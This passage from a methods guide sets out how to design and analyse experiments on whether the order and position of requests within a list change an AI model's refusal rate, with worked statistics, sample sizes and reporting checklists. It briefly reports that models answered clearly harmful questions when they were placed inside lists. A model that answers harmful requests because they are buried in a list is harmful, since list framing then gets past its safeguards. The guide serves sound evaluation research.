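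A Williams square, a design from 1949, fixes this without adding any lists.

| List | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | F | C | E | D |
| 2 | B | C | A | D | F | E |
| 3 | C | D | B | E | A | F |
| 4 | D | E | C | F | B | A |
| 5 | E | F | D | A | C | B |
| 6 | F | A | E | B | D | C |

The first list starts with A and then takes letters alternately from the two ends of what remains: B, F, C, E, D. Each later list moves every letter one step along the alphabet, with F going back to A. Across the six lists, each item appears once in each position and directly follows every other item exactly once. D, for example, follows E in list 1, A in list 2, C in list 3, F in list 5 and B in list 6, and it comes first in list 4. Lists 4, 5 and 6 are lists 1, 2 and 3 reversed, so each item comes before any other in exactly three lists.

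The square doesn't balance items that are not adjacent. For instance, the item two places before A is always B or F. To avoid building this pattern into the results, the experimenter can use several squares and randomly assign the requests to letters for each one.

An odd number of items usually needs two Latin squares. In *Ptolemy* (2026), 12 people tried three interfaces for data analysis, with two people assigned to each of the six possible orders. With an even number of items, the saving in orders grows quickly as items are added. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used ten of the more than 3.6 million possible orders of ten therapeutic frameworks. It ran each model three times on each of the ten orders for each of 15 case descriptions, making 450 runs per model.

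#### When carry-over doesn't cancel

Counterbalancing removes carry-over from a comparison only if the carry-over is symmetric, as *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* (2025) explains. Suppose a model refuses requests A and B 50% of the time each when they are sent alone, and the experimenter then sends them one per turn, in both orders.

| | A's refusal rate, averaged over both orders | B's refusal rate, averaged over both orders |
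|---|---|---|
| Each raises refusal of the other by 10 points | 55% | 55% |
| A lowers refusal of B by 10 points, B raises refusal of A by 20 | 60% | 45% |

In the first row, the comparison between A and B is right, although both rates are too high. In the second, the model seems to refuse A much more often than B, even with perfect balance, although it refuses them equally often when each is sent alone. A borderline request and a harmless one are unlikely to affect each other equally, so it is better to compare them by their refusal rates when sent alone.

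A single square also can't show what would happen if the test item appeared with different items, because all six lists contain the same ones. Measuring a neighbour effect requires at least one more square that keeps the test item and changes the others.

### Lists of different lengths

The experimenter can vary the length of the list to separate the effect of the items before a request from the effect of the items after it.

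| | Items before | Items after |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd of 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 3rd of 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 6th of 9 | 5 | 3 |

Comparing the first two rows shows the effect of adding three items after the request, and comparing the first and last rows shows the effect of adding three before it. The added items have to be of the same kind as the others, or the type of surrounding items changes along with the length of the list.

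No design can independently vary the number of items before a request, the number after it and the total length of the list, because any two determine the third. The same data can therefore support a finding that "later items are refused more in lists of any length" and a finding about the number of items that follow. Padding a short list with irrelevant text, as Kim and colleagues did, checks whether the extra text in a longer list matters.

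### A regression model for refusal

With several lengths and sets of companions, there are too many combinations to compare one by one. A logistic model can estimate the separate effects together. It describes the log-odds of refusal, which can take any value, instead of the probability p, which has to stay between 0 and 1:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + u_i + L\left[\lambda + \beta_k + \gamma h + \delta(n-6) + v_r\right]$$

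- α is the log-odds that the model refuses a typical item alone, and u for item i is how far that item lies above or below it.
- L is 1 in a list and 0 when the item is alone, so everything in the brackets disappears for the baseline.
- λ is the effect of being first in a list of six whose other items the model never refuses alone.
- β for place k is the further effect of being in that place instead of first.
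- h is the companions' average refusal rate when they are asked alone, from 0 to 1, and γ is the strength of their effect.
- n is the length of the list, and δ is the effect of each item beyond six.
- v for reply r allows for the fact that labels from one reply tend to go together. A model that declines the whole list in one sentence produces six refusals with one decision.

Take an item whose log-odds alone are 0.4, and suppose that λ is −1, β for fourth place is 0.6, γ is 2 and δ is −0.1. For a typical reply, where v is zero, the model gives:

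| Where the item appears | Log-odds | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1st of 6, companions never refused alone | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4th of 6, same kind of companions | 0 | 50% |
| 4th of 6, companions refused half the time alone | 1.0 | 73% |
| 4th of 9, companions never refused alone | −0.3 | 43% |

Moving one item from first to fourth place raises its refusal rate by 15 points. For another item, which the model refuses 98% of the time when it is presented alone, the same move raises the rate only from 95% to 97%. Results reported as log-odds or odds ratios should therefore also include the change in percentage points.

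Other evaluations already use models of this kind. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) gave each prompt its own starting level, as u does here. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) used a linear model of scores from AI raters, with separate terms for the patient, the order of the prompt and the repeated run.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how statistical models can split up the variation in test results. In one example from NIST's announcement summarising the guide, a set of AI models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On word problems about tables, they were fairly consistent on each question but did better on some questions than others. On logical fallacies, they were less consistent on each question, and their scores varied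 less between questions. An average refusal rate of 50% can likewise come from a model that refuses each request half the time or from one that always refuses the same half of the requests.

The formula above gains its extra precision by assuming that position has the same effect on every item and that only the companions' average matters, not which companion is next to the item. With enough data, the experimenter can relax both assumptions by adding terms. She should also fit the formula to each language model separately, since the models that Kim and colleagues tested had different patterns across positions.

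### Comparing the conditions as assigned

To test whether a borderline request at the top of a list affects the reply to the second item, a researcher should put a borderline request first in a random half of the lists and a harmless one first in the other half, then compare all the replies to the second item between the two halves. Sorting the lists by whether the model refused the first item would compare different kinds of requests, as Jordan's study showed.

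An analysis of all the replies has to include those that are hard to grade. Jordan's two graders disagreed on 18.3% of replies to test-suite requests asked alone, but on only 11.1% of replies to those that followed an earlier turn. Dropping the disagreements would have removed a larger share of the replies to requests asked alone, so Jordan counted them as non-compliance. Jordan then checked how far the results could shift if every reply without an agreed grade were given whichever grade would change them most. Asking for the larger version first would still have raised Opus 5's compliance by at least 33.5 points, while the effect on Gemini 3 Flash could have been anything from −27.2 to +18.0 points.

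If a reply to a list is cut off at the length limit, the missing answers are always the last ones. Counting them as refusals would create a false recency effect, and counting them as safe answers would create a false drop in harmful answers at the end of the list. It's better to set the limit high enough for every answer and report any reply that still reaches it.

### How many items and how many replies

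The number of replies needed depends mostly on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two refusal rates at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

independent replies. For rates of 45% and 55%, this is 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390.

| Refusal rates to tell apart | Replies per condition |
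|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | 21 |
| 45% and 55% | about 390 |
| 48% and 52% | about 2,450 |
| 50% and 52% | about 9,800 |

A few dozen replies are enough to detect the largest differences in the list experiments. Detecting an effect of about two points, the average in Gallup's telephone polls, would take nearly 10,000 replies per condition.

The formula assumes independent replies, and ten replies to the same request aren't independent evidence about requests in general. If the experimenter always takes the model's most probable next token, the repeats may not even differ. Jordan estimated how the margin of error for Opus 5 would change with the number of items and replies:

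| Items | Replies per item in each condition | Margin of error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | ±19.4 |
| 60 | 1 | ±12.9 |
| 60 | 10 | ±8.6 |

Sixty replies from 60 items give a better estimate than 100 replies from 10 items, because the effect varied greatly between items, with a standard deviation of about 31 points. If a position effect varied as much, detecting an average change of 10 points would take about 200 items with one reply each per condition, or about 93 items with ten replies each. Using 200 items requires far fewer replies in total, but Jordan found at most 144 borderline requests for any one model, so repeating each request may be the only choice.

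The margin of error has to reflect this variation between items. One way to do this is to resample items. The experimenter calculates the difference between the two conditions for each item, then draws the same number of items at random, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. She repeats the draw thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages gives the interval. Resampling single replies would make the interval too narrow, because it would count ten replies to one odd request as ten independent pieces of evidence. If each list contains several test items, she should resample whole sets of items that appeared together.

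Comparing every pair of positions also raises the risk of a false positive, since six positions make 15 pairs. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* handled a similar problem by correcting its main tests for multiple comparisons and labelling the others exploratory. In a refusal test, a single planned comparison, such as first position against last, is easier to interpret.

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that order has no effect. To claim that the effect is negligible, the experimenter has to state beforehand how small an effect she would ignore, and the whole confidence interval has to fall within that range. Fitch applied this test to position and couldn't call the effect negligible in any of the ten wordings, though it might have been in two.

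### Screening for saturation

Saturation can hide an order effect, so the experimenter should screen for saturation with a rule fixed in advance. Kang did this using the probabilities of one-token answers.

A refusal usually takes more than one token, so the experimenter has to estimate its probability from repeated replies. Jordan's screen required at least one refusal and one non-refusal in four replies, which a request with a true refusal rate of 95% has a 19% chance of passing. Requiring two to eight refusals in ten replies lowers that chance to 9%, and 98% of requests with a true rate of 50% still pass.

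The replies used to screen requests shouldn't also serve as the baseline, because some requests pass the screen by luck. Jordan's analysis of GPT-5.6 sol shows how this can affect a result. The model always answered 26 of the 60 questions when they were asked alone. On the other 34, asking for the larger version first lowered compliance by 13.5 points, a significant drop. When Jordan used half of the replies to identify the questions the model always answered and the other half to measure the baseline, the drop was 12.1 points and no longer significant (p = 0.064).

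Some saturated requests are still worth keeping. The harmful questions in the list experiments were saturated when asked alone, which is why the harmful answers in lists were alarming. The experimenter can use three groups: borderline requests to look for changes in either direction, clearly harmful requests to look for failures, and clearly harmless requests to look for over-refusal. She should report the groups separately, since an average over all three would mostly reflect their sizes.

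### Requests that share a server

Server batching keeps different users' requests in separate texts, unlike a numbered list, but it can still change a reply through rounding. The order in which a computer adds numbers can depend on how many texts are in the batch. The resulting tiny differences can change which token is most probable, so replies can vary even when the system always chooses the most probable token.

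In the 2026 paired-testing study, Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which batching had seemed to change how one of three small models handled a prompt. With standard serving software, 22 of the 55 labels flipped. When the same cases ran with a setting that keeps the arithmetic the same for any batch size, no labels flipped and the text of the replies didn't change. Rounding differences between batch sizes therefore caused the flips, at least for these models on this software and hardware.

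Kadadekar chose cases that had already looked unstable, so the 22 out of 55 isn't a rate for ordinary requests. Across 15 models, automatic graders found changed labels on 0% to 2.39% of safety prompts. Models whose wording changed more under batching also tended to have more changed labels (a correlation of 0.91), so comparing the texts is an easy way to spot an unstable model.

Kadadekar separately tested whether it mattered which prompts shared a batch, and found no overall effect. Of the 31 flips, 28 were towards the less safe reply, which is lopsided, but the number of flips is small.

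Server batching can distort an order experiment if the conditions run under different loads, for example if all the single requests go out at a quiet time and all the lists at a busy one. Kang found a distortion of this kind while checking the software, reran the affected checks one text at a time and got the same verdicts. An experimenter who runs her own server can turn on the batch-invariant setting. With a commercial model, she can't control the batches, but she can send the conditions in random order over the same period. This also protects the comparison if the company updates the model halfway through.

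### What to report

A reader should be able to find the following in any report of a refusal test with lists:

- the rate it estimates (alone, average or worst position), and the kinds of requests and lists it is meant to represent
- the model version, dates, system prompt and sampling settings, and the serving set-up if known
- the full template, including any instruction that discourages refusal, and whether the baseline had the same instruction
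- the method of ordering, with counts of how often each item had each place and each direct predecessor
- the refusal rate of every item alone, including the companions
- the screening rule, fixed in advance, and the number of items it removed
- refusal rates for each item in each place, with harmful and harmless items kept apart
- the treatment of skipped items, cut-off replies and disagreements between graders
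- the numbers of items and replies, the planned comparisons, and intervals that allow for variation between items
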